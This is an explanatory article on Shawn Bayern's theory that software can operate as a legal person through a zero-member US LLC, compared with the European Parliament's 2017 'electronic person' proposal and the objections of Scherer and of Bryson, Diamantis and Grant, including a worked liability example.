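# Shawn Bayern's company-law route and the debate over legal personhood for AI

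## How does Bayern say software can act as a legal person under existing law?

The debate over legal personhood for artificial intelligence concerns whether an AI system could hold rights and duties of its own, as people and companies do, or must remain a tool that belongs to someone else. Lawrence Solum, an American legal scholar, examined the question in 1992, and in 2017 the European Parliament suggested a new legal status for advanced robots. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University and a former software developer, has argued since 2014 that no new status is necessary in the United States. On his reading, existing company law already lets software make contracts and own property through a company that has no owners. His claim is about what the law permits, and his legal articles mostly leave aside whether anyone should want such companies.

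### Legal persons and limited liability companies

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Every human being is one, and so is a company, which can own a warehouse, sign a lease or sue a supplier in its own name. The law treats companies this way largely for convenience. Bayern (2014) points out in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that lawmakers treat a business for many purposes as if it were an individual, so the ordinary law of property, contract and procedure applies to it. This saves them from writing separate rules for how each type of business holds property and goes to court.

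The limited liability company, or LLC, is a flexible and very common US business entity. An organizer creates one by filing a short certificate with a state government. Delaware's statute makes an LLC "a separate legal entity", as *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes, so the company's property and debts are its own. Its owners, called members, are normally not liable for its debts. They set the rules for running the company in an operating agreement, a private contract that outsiders generally never see. State law fills any gaps in the agreement. Most of these state rules are defaults that the agreement can replace, and the rest are mandatory. Much of Bayern's argument depends on which rules are defaults and which are mandatory.

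Bayern proposes a way for software to work through a company that no person controls from within. He does not dispute that software has no legal personhood by itself. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. If an online storage program accepts a customer's order, for example, the contract is between the customer and the business that runs the program.

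### Thin personhood and verifiable output

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) uses a "thin conception" of legal personhood, meaning the capacity to perform basic legal acts such as entering a contract, owning property, suing and being sued. Bayern's more technical definition borrows from the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who sorted legal relations into types in 1917. It defines a legal person as anything to which the law can ascribe a right, a duty, a power or another relation of that kind. This conception does not include constitutional rights, such as the disputed right of US corporations to spend money on politics. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of 'Autonomous Organizations'* (2021), Bayern remarks that legal persons already differ in what they can do. For example, corporations cannot marry and two humans cannot merge.

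Bayern links companies to software through agreements. Parties can make their rights depend on almost any fact, including the output of a program. Bayern took the idea partly from a colleague who did not know what he earned and was due a raise through a bulk computer process. Possibly no human knew the new figure, yet the raise was binding. Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), which first appeared in 2015, generalizes from such cases. It describes agreements as "isomorphic with algorithms", meaning that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to any state of a process that others can discern. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, named this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle" and looked for counterparts in German, Swiss and UK law.

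Software qualifies if someone can prove its output to a court, regardless of how intelligent the software is. A simple escrow program, which holds money until two parties have done what they promised, qualifies as readily as a thinking robot from fiction, and Bayern adds that even a procedure carried out by people would qualify. He therefore avoids the question that had occupied earlier writers, which was how intelligent a machine must be before it deserves legal standing.

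Bayern argues that an agreement to do whatever a program determines is not too vague to enforce, because US courts enforce far vaguer agreements and the drafter can always add detail. He draws the concern about vagueness from his colleague Lauren Scholz's work on algorithmic contracts.

### The four steps

An automated online storage service, similar to one Bayern and colleagues describe, shows how the technique would work. The program takes payment from customers, rents disk space from large providers such as Amazon or Oracle, and returns files on request. Its creator, whom Bayern calls the founder, would take these steps.

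1. The founder files the paperwork for an LLC with a state and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the company acts as the program determines. When the program accepts an order, the company has made a contract.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC whatever the service needs, including its equipment, the rights in its code and some working money.
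4. The founder withdraws from the LLC, which now has no members.

This leaves a zero-member LLC, which owns the servers and the money and is the party to every customer contract. In 2014 Bayern was especially interested in Bitcoin because a program can hold and send it without a bank. That is less important with an LLC, since a company can open a bank account.

A company run by software needs somebody to answer for it in court, because a defendant that never responds can lose by default, however weak the claim. A sophisticated program might find a lawyer when the need arose. For a simple one, Bayern suggests that the founder put a lawyer on retainer from the start, with power only to defend the company against lawsuits. Although no human owner can overrule the program from inside, the company is still subject to outside law like any other. Customers can sue it, regulators can restrict it,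 and the state can seek to dissolve it.

The first and third steps are routine, although lawyers once regarded even the one-owner company as a dubious loophole. Bayern chose the LLC because other business forms fit less well. A general partnership takes two people to start. The model corporation statute lets shareholders rewrite much of a corporation's governance by agreement, but Bayern points out in the notes to his 2016 article that they cannot agree to have no shareholders.

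### The rule against staying memberless

After the fourth step, the company normally has a limited time before it dissolves. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. This model statute underlies the LLC laws of more than twenty states, by Bayern's count in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019). The drafters had reason to allow a gap. Bayern gives the case of a family company whose agreement lets certain children become members within thirty days of the surviving parent's death. For up to a month nobody owns the company, and it would make little sense for it to dissolve in the meantime.

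Bayern argues that the 90-day rule is only a default. The uniform act lists the provisions that no operating agreement may override. The list includes a court's power to dissolve a company at a member's request, for example for fraud or oppression, but not the 90-day rule. In 2014 he acknowledged that the omission might be an oversight. By 2019 he could cite the official comment on a later revision, which describes all the act's grounds for dissolution as default rules except those involving courts or state administrators. If the 90-day rule is a default, the storage company's operating agreement can cancel it, and the company carries on.

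State statutes differ on how long a company may go without members. New York's allows 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides, while Virginia's sets no default limit. Bayern finds support in both, but the support is uneven. A "period" would ordinarily end, and such provisions help a company find a new owner after the last one has died or left, which the storage company is not trying to do. The uniform act supports him better, because he needs only to show that the parties may opt out of a rule.

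Dissolution also does not destroy an LLC at once. It begins "winding up", when the company collects what it is owed and pays its debts. During that time, which can last for years, the company can still sue, and people who are not members may manage the process. Bayern infers that software could run a company even then. This helps his argument only a little, since a company that is winding up is supposed to be closing its business, and the storage service is meant to attract new customers.

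### Scherer's objection

Matthew Scherer disputed the fourth step in a series of blog posts in 2017 and then in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). His central argument is that an LLC that loses its last member no longer fits the statutory definition, and so is no longer an LLC. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", and the uniform act and the state laws based on it describe companies managed by members or by managers. Scherer also took the New York statute's use of "him or her" for a manager as a sign that legislators meant humans to keep ultimate control.

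Bayern replied in 2019 that a statute's operative rules settle what happens to a company and when, while a definition only fixes the meaning of a word. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and a separate section on dissolution sets out when an LLC with no members survives. It would be odd for the definition to end a company that the dissolution section allows to survive. Bayern cites the drafting rules of the Uniform Law Commission, which produced the uniform act. Under those rules, drafters should keep substantive provisions out of definitions. The uniform act's wording on management supports Scherer even less, because it defines a member-managed company as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so every LLC is one or the other, with or without members. As for the pronouns, companies have long managed other companies in New York.

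He adds that memberless LLCs are not new. Virginia's statute and the uniform act both allow an LLC to exist before it has any members. Lawyers use this to form "shelf" companies in advance and keep them until a client needs one.

Bayern has the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether a company without members can still be an LLC. Since a company can lawfully begin without members, or lose them for months, it does not by definition stop being an LLC when the last one leaves. But a shelf company does no business while it waits for members, and Bayern himself grants that existing memberless companies serve more limited purposes than his. The legal texts neither plainly rule out nor plainly describe a permanent memberless company that does business.

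Scherer also argues that judges would find the outcome absurd whatever the wording. Bayern responds by asking how the issue would reach a judge, since nobody has to announce that an LLC has lost its members. By the time anyone objected, the storage company might have completed millions of transactions, and it is hard to see who they would have wronged or what good it would do to reverse them. In another example, a robot's company buys a house for $350,000 and still owns it when it is worth $390,000. Bayern asks whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money too. These are good reasons for a court to leave past deals alone, but weaker reasons for letting the company continue, since a judge could respect every existing contract and still order the business to wind up.

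### Two ways to keep members without giving them control

Bayern offers two alternatives in case courts insist that an LLC have members. In the first, the founder creates two LLCs, A and B, each with an operating agreement that defers to the software. The founder makes A a member of B and B a member of A, then withdraws from both. Each company now has one member, so rules about memberless companies do not apply. Corporation statutes commonly bar the voting of shares held in such a loop, because managers could otherwise use them to entrench themselves. LLC statutes typically have no equivalent, and the storage program could keep running without a vote by either company.

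The second alternative keeps human members but makes it practically impossible for them to act. Bayern calls the obstacles "vetogates", a term from political science for the points at which opponents can block a bill. In his extreme version, the founder pays 1,000 scattered people, mostly strangers to each other, a token sum to become members. Any business decision or change to the operating agreement needs 990 of them to take part and agree. Twenty have promised, for a further small payment, always to vote no. That leaves at most 980 votes available, so the agreement stays as it is. Four sympathetic people would probably be enough if the operating agreement required all four to consent to any interference with the software and they signed contracts not to seek dissolution.

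Keeping a single founder on as a member would be a worse solution, because by default a sole member can rewrite the operating agreement at any time and could use that power to take the storage company's money.

Courts can dissolve an LLC whose members are deadlocked, though they seldom do. Under the uniform act, no agreement can remove that power. Bayern quotes a New York appellate court which held that deadlock justifies dissolution only when the company cannot operate under its agreement to achieve its purpose. A storage service that runs itself is doing what its agreement provides, so its members' deadlock might not justify dissolution. Cross-ownership is more open to challenge because, although it satisfies a definition that requires a member, it does not answer Scherer's broader argument that legislators intended humans to have final authority.

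Bayern also observes that a founder could ignore the rules and name a false member, probably without anyone finding out. That may be true, but it is a point about enforcement and does not show that the structure is lawful.

### One state is enough

Each of the fifty states has its own LLC statute, and Bayern's argument needs to work under only one of them. US courts apply the law of the state where a company was organized to questions about its internal governance, including who its members are. This rule is called the internal affairs doctrine, and the US Supreme Court described it in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982). A storage company organized in a permissive state could therefore serve customers in other states without having to prove that those states would have let it form, though it would ordinarily have to register there as an out-of-state company. Bayern notes in his 2016 article that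 registration does not ordinarily change a company's internal affairs, and that a company that fails to register usually faces little consequence beyond being unable to sue in the state's courts until it does. Other states can still regulate the company's conduct.

As of December 2026, no reported court decision appears to have addressed a permanently memberless LLC run by software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says more generally that legal personhood "has not (yet) been ascribed" to any AI. Suitable cases may be scarce. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, observes that no corporation today entirely eliminates managerial discretion. Some scholars have accepted Bayern's reading without a court ruling. The abstract of Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) says he "demonstrated" that anyone can confer legal personhood on an algorithm, though LoPucki considers the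 result dangerous. Bayern is more cautious than some of his titles suggest, and concedes in the 2021 interview that "in law, everything is subject to dispute."

Laws in Vermont and Wyoming give Bayern's approach some indirect support. Vermont allows LLCs whose governance runs wholly or partly through a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Wyoming allows LLCs in the form of decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, which typically use such ledgers to carry out their members' decisions. Bayern regards these statutes as almost "safe harbors" for his techniques. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that the legal status in Wyoming belongs to the organization, not to any autonomous system within it. This doesn't undermine Bayern's approach, which treats the company as the legal person and the software only as the source of its decisions.

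### The 2021 book and later work

Bayern's *Autonomous Organizations* (2021) collects these arguments and examines their consequences for the rest of private law, chiefly contracts, property and torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). One problem, which the 2019 essay had set aside, is that fraud requires intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when a program runs the company. If the storage service advertises backups that it never makes, a customer who alleges fraud may find no human who meant to deceive. The book proposes that private law focus significantly less on intent, a change Bayern also favors for other reasons.

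Another chapter argues that the law of agency, which governs how one person acts for another, suits software badly. The book also considers how an operating agreement can become outdated. An agreement written for the storage market of 2021 might still bind the company a century later, with no member able to amend it. Bayern discusses possible remedies, including dissolution by a court and reformation, a court's power to rewrite a document.

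Bayern's curriculum vitae lists several forthcoming chapters on related subjects, including "Legal Personhood and Legal Interfaces", "Superintelligence and Private Law Reasoning" and "Adaptations to AI in Corporate Governance". Another, "Are Bespoke DAO Forms Needed in Organizational Law?", is directly relevant to the entity route, because a legislature has less reason to create a special type of company for software if the ordinary LLC already works. The CV also lists a short 2026 piece, "Autonomous Organizations and the Decline of Anthropocentric Law", whose title suggests that it looks beyond company statutes to the assumption that law exists to order relations among humans.

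## How does the European Parliament's "electronic person" differ from Bayern's company?

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the law might one day treat some robots as persons in their own right. Under Bayern's proposal, only the company is a legal person. Bayern began by asking how software could do business, while the Parliament began with a worry about accidents in which a robot injures someone and no human is clearly at fault.

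### What the resolution asked for

The idea of an "electronic person" takes up one clause of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017. The Parliament cannot initiate most EU laws, so it used the resolution to ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose one. According to the Parliament's press release on the vote, *Robots et intelligence artificielle* (2017), the Commission did not have to follow the recommendations but had to explain any refusal.

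The resolution starts from what it presents as a gap in liability law. At the time, a victim could recover from a manufacturer, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided the harm, or from the producer of a defective product. But a robot that learns from its own experience might cause harm that nobody could have foreseen, without any defect the victim could prove. The law could then hold no one responsible, leaving an accountability gap.

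Paragraph 59 asks the Commission to consider "all possible legal solutions" and lists six:

- compulsory insurance for some categories of robots, which producers or owners would buy, as car owners do
- a compensation fund, which would pay, among other things, where no insurance covers the damage
- limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or jointly take out insurance
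- a choice between one general fund and a fund for each category of robot, with either a single fee or regular contributions
- a public register linking each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had contributed and how far the fund's liability went
- "in the long run", a status of electronic person for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they cause.

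Other passages make the last option look even more tentative. Paragraph 56 says that, for the present, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". The annex, which sets out what the requested law should contain, calls for compulsory insurance and a fund but does not mention electronic persons. The Parliament therefore recommended insurance and asked only for a study of personhood. Even without personhood, a registered robot with its own fund, whose contributors had limited liability, would have much in common with a company.

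Sources give different counts for the vote. The press release gives 396 in favor, 123 against and 85 abstentions, as does the next day's news report, Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017). The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary of the procedure, gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions for the same resolution. The Polish-language minutes of the sitting, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), list 28 roll-call votes on the report, and only the last was on the whole resolution. The count of 451 to 138 may come from one of the others. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg Socialist who was the report's rapporteur, was unhappy with the result, but her complaint in the press release was that the right had ignored the effects of robots on jobs.

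### The open letter and Delvaux's reply

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter against the idea in March 2018. The Commission was drafting its first communication on AI and robotics, and in her appeal for signatures she warned that it might include legal personality for robots (SIDO Lyon, 2018). The letter had 162 signatories on 13 April, by Agence Europe's count, and 257 on 8 June (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). They included robotics researchers, lawyers, ethicists and business leaders.

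The letter's technical objection was that the Parliament had misjudged robots. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* quotes the letter's complaint of "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots". The signatories also thought the Parliament had only a superficial grasp of how robots learn and how unpredictable they are. This objection weakens as systems become more capable.

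The letter's signatories objected on legal grounds that no existing model of personality fits a robot. According to the French lawyer Deleporte (2018), they rejected the models of the natural person, the company and the trust. In a passage that UP' Magazine quotes, they argued that a company implies natural persons behind it who represent and direct it. A trust, in which one person manages property for the benefit of another, also ultimately needs a human manager.

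The ethical objection was to the natural-person model. A robot with the status of a human being would hold human rights, such as rights to dignity and pay, and the signatories thought this would undermine people's rights. Cuddy (2018) reported this warning under the headline *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, which presented it as the letter's main point.

Delvaux replied on 13 April that the Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to analyze the consequences and explore the legal issues. A few days later, Leaders League's *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018) quoted her as saying that "there is no way a robot should be treated like a human being". The resolution supports her, since paragraph 59 covers responsibility for damage and does not mention dignity or pay.

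Her reply does not answer the objection about companies, which also matters for Bayern. If he is right about US law, a company can lawfully exist with no humans behind it, and the signatories' description of companies is not true everywhere. They could respond that the law recognizes companies because people stand behind them, and that a zero-member LLC takes advantage of rules written for another purpose. That would be a reason not to allow such companies, but it would not show that Bayern misreads the law.

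### The later EU position

The Commission had shown little enthusiasm from the start. The Parliament Magazine reported that in the plenary debate before the 2017 vote, the Commission's representative pointed out that existing EU laws on machinery and product safety already applied to robots. *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, the communication that Nevejans had worried about, came out in April 2018 and did not propose electronic personality.

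In November 2019 the Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies rejected the idea of an electronic person in its report *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*. The group found that harm from even fully autonomous technology can generally be traced to risks created by existing persons or companies. Where it cannot, the group preferred giving those persons or companies new duties to creating a new kind of person. It added that an electronic person could not pay anyone without assets of its own. Giving it a fixed sum would in effect cap liability, and victims would then try to reach the people behind it. Courts occasionally allow this with companies, by "piercing the corporate veil". The group said it was considering only liability and took no position on how company law should develop, so its report does not settle whether software may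 run a company.

The Parliament changed its position on 20 October 2020, in a resolution on civil liability for AI. It stated that giving AI systems legal personality was not necessary, because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Its draft regulation would have made operators of high-risk systems strictly liable (without proof of fault) for up to €2 million for death or injury. In 2022 the Commission proposed a narrower AI Liability Directive, which would mainly have made it easier for victims to prove fault, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

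The EU did adopt a new Product Liability Directive, number 2024/2853, which member states must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. They may also presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The rules place liability on manufacturers and other businesses in the supply chain, which addresses much of the problem that the 2017 resolution described. A manufacturer can be any natural or legal person, so a company run by software could be one.

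### The two routes side by side

| | Electronic person | Bayern's company |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the person? | A legislature, by defining a new status | A private founder, by forming an LLC and then withdrawing |
| Is new legislation necessary? | Yes | No, if Bayern reads the LLC statutes correctly |
| Which systems qualify? | At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots | Any process whose output someone can prove to a court |
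| What is the status for? | Mainly compensation for damage | Contracts, property and lawsuits |
| Who pays for harm? | The robot, presumably from insurance or a fund | The company, from its own assets |

Legislation could of course create a company form for AI as well, and Argentina has been debating a bill on companies run by AI.

Fewer systems would qualify as electronic persons than could use Bayern's company-law route. The resolution's definition of a smart robot requires "at least a minor physical support", which the storage program arguably lacks, since it rents disk space on other firms' machines.

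Neither kind of personality provides money by itself. Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, who is owed €300,000. If the robot is an electronic person with no fund or insurance, the pedestrian has a claim against a machine that owns nothing. If the robot belongs to a memberless company with €10,000 in the bank, the pedestrian can collect at most €10,000 from the company. With compulsory insurance, the insurer pays whether or not the robot is a person. The resolution discusses where the money would come from, whereas under Bayern's technique the amount depends on what the founder contributes and what the company earns. A legislature could still require such companies to carry insurance.

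### German, Swiss and UK law

In 2017, Bayern and colleagues examined whether the entity route would work in Europe, but took no position on whether it should. The same year, one of those colleagues, Thomas Grant, criticized the Parliament's resolution in an article he wrote with Joanna Bryson and Mihailis Diamantis.

One person can form a GmbH, the German equivalent of the LLC, and the company can later lose its only member, for example by inheriting its own shares when that member dies. German scholars have argued about the resulting *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, or "no-man company", since Max Hachenburg wrote about it in 1915. Some think any step that creates one is void. Hachenburg thought it could last indefinitely, but most scholars hold that it can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves.

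The main practical argument against a permanent no-man company is that it has nobody to make its decisions. Bayern and colleagues reply that software could make them. That is a good answer to this argument, but it does not address the objection that such companies would evade the separate law of foundations. German law also requires a GmbH's managing directors to be human. The article says that a GmbH's member must be human too, which is doubtful, since German companies routinely own GmbH subsidiaries outright.

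Swiss law is stricter about members but more accommodating for one kind of entity. The article's Swiss section draws on a 2016 working paper in which co-author Daniel Häusermann, of the University of St. Gallen, responded to Bayern. A Swiss corporation cannot own all its own shares, because it may not vote them and nobody would be left to vote at its annual meeting. The same reasoning rules out a subsidiary owning its parent, which is close to Bayern's suggestion of two LLCs that own each other. Corporations and LLCs must also have a human director or managing officer. Software could still run the business day to day, but a court might hold the director liable for the software's decisions as if the director had made them. A shareholder could promise to cover that risk.

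A Swiss foundation looks more promising because it never has members. It consists of property dedicated to a purpose. The storage service might qualify if its purpose were to serve its users, but a foundation that ran software only for the software's sake might be invalid because it would have no beneficiaries. The foundation would still need a board of trustees, which the Swiss authorities require to have at least three people, and it would be under permanent government supervision. In Häusermann's analysis, a foundation therefore avoids the problem of members, but humans remain in control.

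In the UK, an ordinary company must have at least one human director. A limited liability partnership (LLP) is more flexible because it needs no board and its two or more members can all be companies. Two companies could form an LLP and agree that it will act as the software determines. The two companies would keep some duties, such as approving the accounts, and each would need a human director if it were a UK company.

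In the more radical version, both members leave an LLP at the same moment. UK law makes a member personally liable for letting an LLP trade for more than six months with fewer than two members, but if both leave together, no member remains to be held liable. No rule dissolves the LLP automatically, but a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and it could eventually be struck off the register because it has no members to approve its accounts. Bayern and colleagues accept that the arrangement is unlikely to be stable, and conclude that none of the European forms is as flexible as the US LLC.

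These requirements may preserve less human control than they appear to. A director who approves whatever the software recommends still satisfies the law, and the article warns that directors who habitually consult a system can come to defer to it.

The open letter raises a concern about human rights, and a similar concern arises with Bayern's company because companies already hold some fundamental rights, such as the right to property. Bayern and colleagues describe three ways a court might treat a company that contains only software. It could grant the usual corporate rights, refuse them because no humans are acting through the company, or allow property rights while withholding others, such as political speech.

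### Recognition across borders

The article ends with the open question of whether a US LLC run by software could operate in Germany. Another co-author, Thomas Burri, argued in a 2018 chapter, *Free Movement of Algorithms*, that if one EU member state accepted such an entity as a legal person, the others might have to recognize it under the EU's internal market rules.

EU law gives businesses formed in one member state the right to establish themselves in the others. In *Centros* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a British company merely because its Danish owners had formed it in Britain to avoid Denmark's minimum capital rules. In *Überseering* (2002), it held that Germany had to recognize a Dutch company's capacity to sue even though German law treated the company as having moved its headquarters to Germany. A founder might likewise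 form the storage company in whichever member state had the most permissive law and then do business across the EU, much as a US founder could choose among the fifty states.

The court allows restrictions that are necessary to protect an important public interest, such as the protection of creditors, and a state could argue that a company with no humans in it threatens such an interest. Burri's argument also requires a member state that permits the entity. Of the three European legal systems in the 2017 article, only Germany's now belongs to a member state, because Switzerland is not in the EU and the UK has left. Most scholars in Germany think that a company without members must eventually dissolve.

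## Do Bryson, Diamantis and Grant defeat Bayern's argument?

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and two lawyers, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, published their case against legal personality for AI in September 2017, seven months after the European Parliament's resolution. They do not defeat Bayern's argument about what US company law allows, because they never discuss it. But they raise a serious objection to any company with no humans behind it: the people it harms may have nobody to hold to account.

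### The case against synthetic persons

*Of, For, and By the People* (Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, 2017) starts from the point that legal personality is a fiction. A legal system treats something as a person when that serves a purpose, whatever its other characteristics. The characteristics of robots therefore neither prevent a legislature from making them legal persons nor oblige it to do so.

Lawmakers can also grant the rights and duties of legal personality separately. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person mainly so that nobody could own it. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warn that if a legislature gave robots "legal personality" without listing the rights and duties, courts would struggle to work out what it had granted. Bayern largely avoids this problem because his thin personhood covers a short list of capacities that LLCs already have.

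A legal right may be unenforceable in practice. Ecuador's constitution gives nature a right to respect and lets anyone in the country sue on its behalf. In 2011 private citizens used this rule to stop a provincial government from widening a road that was damaging a watershed. Without the rule, the right would have been useless, because a watershed cannot go to court. Duties can be just as hard to enforce. The International Court of Justice advised in 1949 that the United Nations could bring legal claims. It took the court another half century to confirm that the UN could be responsible for its own breaches, and there is still no reliable way to sue an international organization.

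Bryson, Diamantis and Grant then argue that a legal system should advance the material interests of the persons it already recognizes and enforce weighty moral rights, favoring humans when equally weighty moral rights conflict. On this view, a new kind of legal person is justified only if its benefits to existing persons outweigh its harms to them. They find no moral need for synthetic persons, since current robots don't meet any widely accepted test of moral standing, and people can choose not to build machines that would. This does little to weaken Bayern's argument, because he does not claim that anyone owes the software anything. The storage company owns its servers because that is convenient.

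The harms of legal personhood for robots matter more to Bayern's argument. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant expect people to use robots as liability shields, giving them risky work so that the robots will owe any damages instead. They also expect some robots to violate people's rights with nobody directing them. They call the result a "legal black hole", because such a robot might have no money left and the other ways of holding a person to account, from an apology to a prison sentence, would achieve little.

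In a blog post the following year, Bryson put the second worry in terms of deterrence. She argues that the law keeps order mainly by penalizing wrongdoing, and that no penalty a court can impose will matter to an AI system. In her view, corporate personality works only to the extent that the humans in control suffer when the corporation does wrong. She concludes that whoever lets a system run autonomously should pay the fine or go to jail, with logs of the system's decisions as evidence.

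### The International Tin Council

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's main precedent for a liability shield is the collapse of the International Tin Council. Governments set up the Council by treaty in the 1950s to steady the price of tin. As Mallory (1990) describes in *Conduct Unbecoming*, it could limit exports from producing countries and ran a buffer stock, buying tin when the price was low and selling when it was high. By the 1980s its members were the United Kingdom, 22 other states and the European Economic Community. Banks considered it an excellent credit risk.

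On 24 October 1985 the Council ran out of money and stopped trading. A minister told the UK Parliament that its gross commitments were more than £800 million (Hansard, 1986), and Mallory puts its liabilities to banks and metal brokers at £900 million. The price of tin fell sharply, and mine closures put tens of thousands of miners out of work. Britain said it would pay its share if the other members paid theirs, but negotiations broke down in March 1986. The creditors sued the member states.

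The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, dismissed the creditors' claims in *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd. v. Australia* (1989). The creditors argued that "International Tin Council" was just a name under which the states traded. Lord Templeman answered that a 1972 order had given the Council the legal capacities of a corporation, so it was separate from its members. The creditors also argued that the states had guaranteed the debts, but in English law only the parties to a contract are liable on it, and the states had signed nothing with the creditors. Lord Templeman found no plausible evidence of a rule of international law that made members pay, and an English court could not have enforced one anyway. The Council had not contracted as the states' agent either, because the order let it contract for itself.

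Lord Griffiths agreed with regret. He thought the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice" and that the governments should pay, but said that only diplomacy could make them. The creditors did recover part of the money through diplomacy. According to Hansard (1990), they settled for £182.5 million, payable in March 1990, and the UK was to contribute up to £31.79 million. The settlement was about a fifth of the liabilities Mallory gives.

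Bryson, Diamantis and Grant blame the outcome on the Council's novelty, which left the judges without useful precedents. The judgment only partly supports them. Lord Templeman said that earlier cases were no help in interpreting the 1972 order, but he thought its meaning was plain and applied the ordinary rule for companies. He said traders had known since *Salomon v. Salomon* in 1897 that it was dangerous to deal with a corporation without security or guarantees from its members. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant also write that nobody could sue the Council in an English court, but one of the creditors had already won a judgment against it and its problem was that the Council had no money.

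The Tin Council case is therefore mostly a warning about limited liability, which exposes creditors of any company to the same risk. Mallory thinks many of the Council's creditors were partly to blame, because they did not reduce their lending after an official warning months before the collapse. A bank can at least ask for a guarantee, which a person injured in the street by a company's machine has no chance to do. The Council also had wealthy members who could eventually be embarrassed into paying something, whereas a zero-member LLC has none.

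### Why veil-piercing fails

Courts can sometimes prevent this kind of injustice by piercing the veil to reach the people behind a company. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant give an example from 1926, when an arbitral tribunal heard a claim on behalf of the Cayuga people. The Cayuga were a legal entity in New York but not in international law, so the tribunal looked past the entity to its individual members. It could do this because its founding treaty required it to apply principles of fairness. In company cases the remedy is rare, and Bryson, Diamantis and Grant quote the US scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who compared it to lightning.

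Veil-piercing also requires a person whom the court can hold liable. An ordinary LLC has members, who may have drained its bank account or used it to commit fraud. The storage company's founder has left, and nobody has replaced them. A court might still hold the founder liable if they created the company to escape a known debt or secretly kept taking its profits. If the founder did neither and kept no control, the usual reasons for piercing may not apply to anyone.

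### How far the article engages with Bayern

The article's main text is about the European Parliament, and neither its footnotes nor its reference list mentions Bayern. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant come closest to his argument in their introduction, where they say sufficient legal tools already exist to carry out proposals for synthetic personhood, but they do not mention the LLC.

Grant knew of Bayern's argument, since *Thomas D Grant*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's profile of him as a former research fellow, lists both this article and the 2017 company-law paper. Bryson later wrote that Grant and Diamantis had influenced the case against synthetic persons far more than she had.

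The two articles are compatible, since Bayern and colleagues took no position on whether the law should allow companies run by software. The second article's omission of such companies is still surprising, because they would have been an obvious example of the danger it describes.

Several of that article's practical objections are also weaker against an LLC than against a robot. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant ask how a robot could own anything, how anyone would sue it and who would speak for it in court. An LLC avoids these problems if its founder has arranged for a lawyer. Bayern and colleagues add that creditors can sue a company after its human participants have gone, and that protecting creditors is one of the main purposes of the rules for that period. The remaining objections are that the company may not have enough money and that no human has a personal reason to make it behave.

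### A $400,000 accident

Suppose a zero-member LLC uses software to run drones that inspect roofs. One drone falls on a passer-by and causes $400,000 of harm, for which the company is liable. The company has $50,000 and no other debts. The table compares what the victim could recover from the company with what they could recover under other arrangements, ignoring legal costs.

| Who can be made to pay | Most the victim recovers | Shortfall |
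|---|---|---|
| The zero-member LLC alone | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| An ordinary LLC with the same assets, without veil-piercing | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| The same ordinary LLC, with veil-piercing | $400,000, if its members can afford it | None |
| Either company and a founder who was personally negligent | $400,000, if the founder can afford it | None |
| Either company, with insurance that covers the whole loss | $400,000 | None |

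The shortfall of $350,000 is the same for both companies unless a court pierces the veil. Any thinly funded company can leave a victim with this loss, whether people or software run it. The victim of the zero-member LLC, however, has no members to pursue for the money.

If courts would pierce the veil in one such case out of ten (an invented figure), and the members could always pay, victims of the ordinary LLC would recover $85,000 on average (nine-tenths of $50,000 plus one-tenth of $400,000). Victims of the zero-member LLC would recover $50,000. Of their $350,000 shortfall, $35,000 would result from the lack of members, and the other $315,000 would arise with either company. A higher chance of veil-piercing would make the difference larger. But an ordinary LLC's members usually take its profits out, while a company without members may let them build up, leaving more for victims.

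Limited liability does not protect founders from claims over their own negligence. If the founder launched the drones without testing them, the victim could sue the founder personally, even after the founder had left. The victim would have to prove that this negligence caused the accident, which would be difficult if the software had changed its behavior over several years. LoPucki also describes how the founder could become harder to sue by acting through another company, which would launch the business, give up its rights in it and then dissolve.

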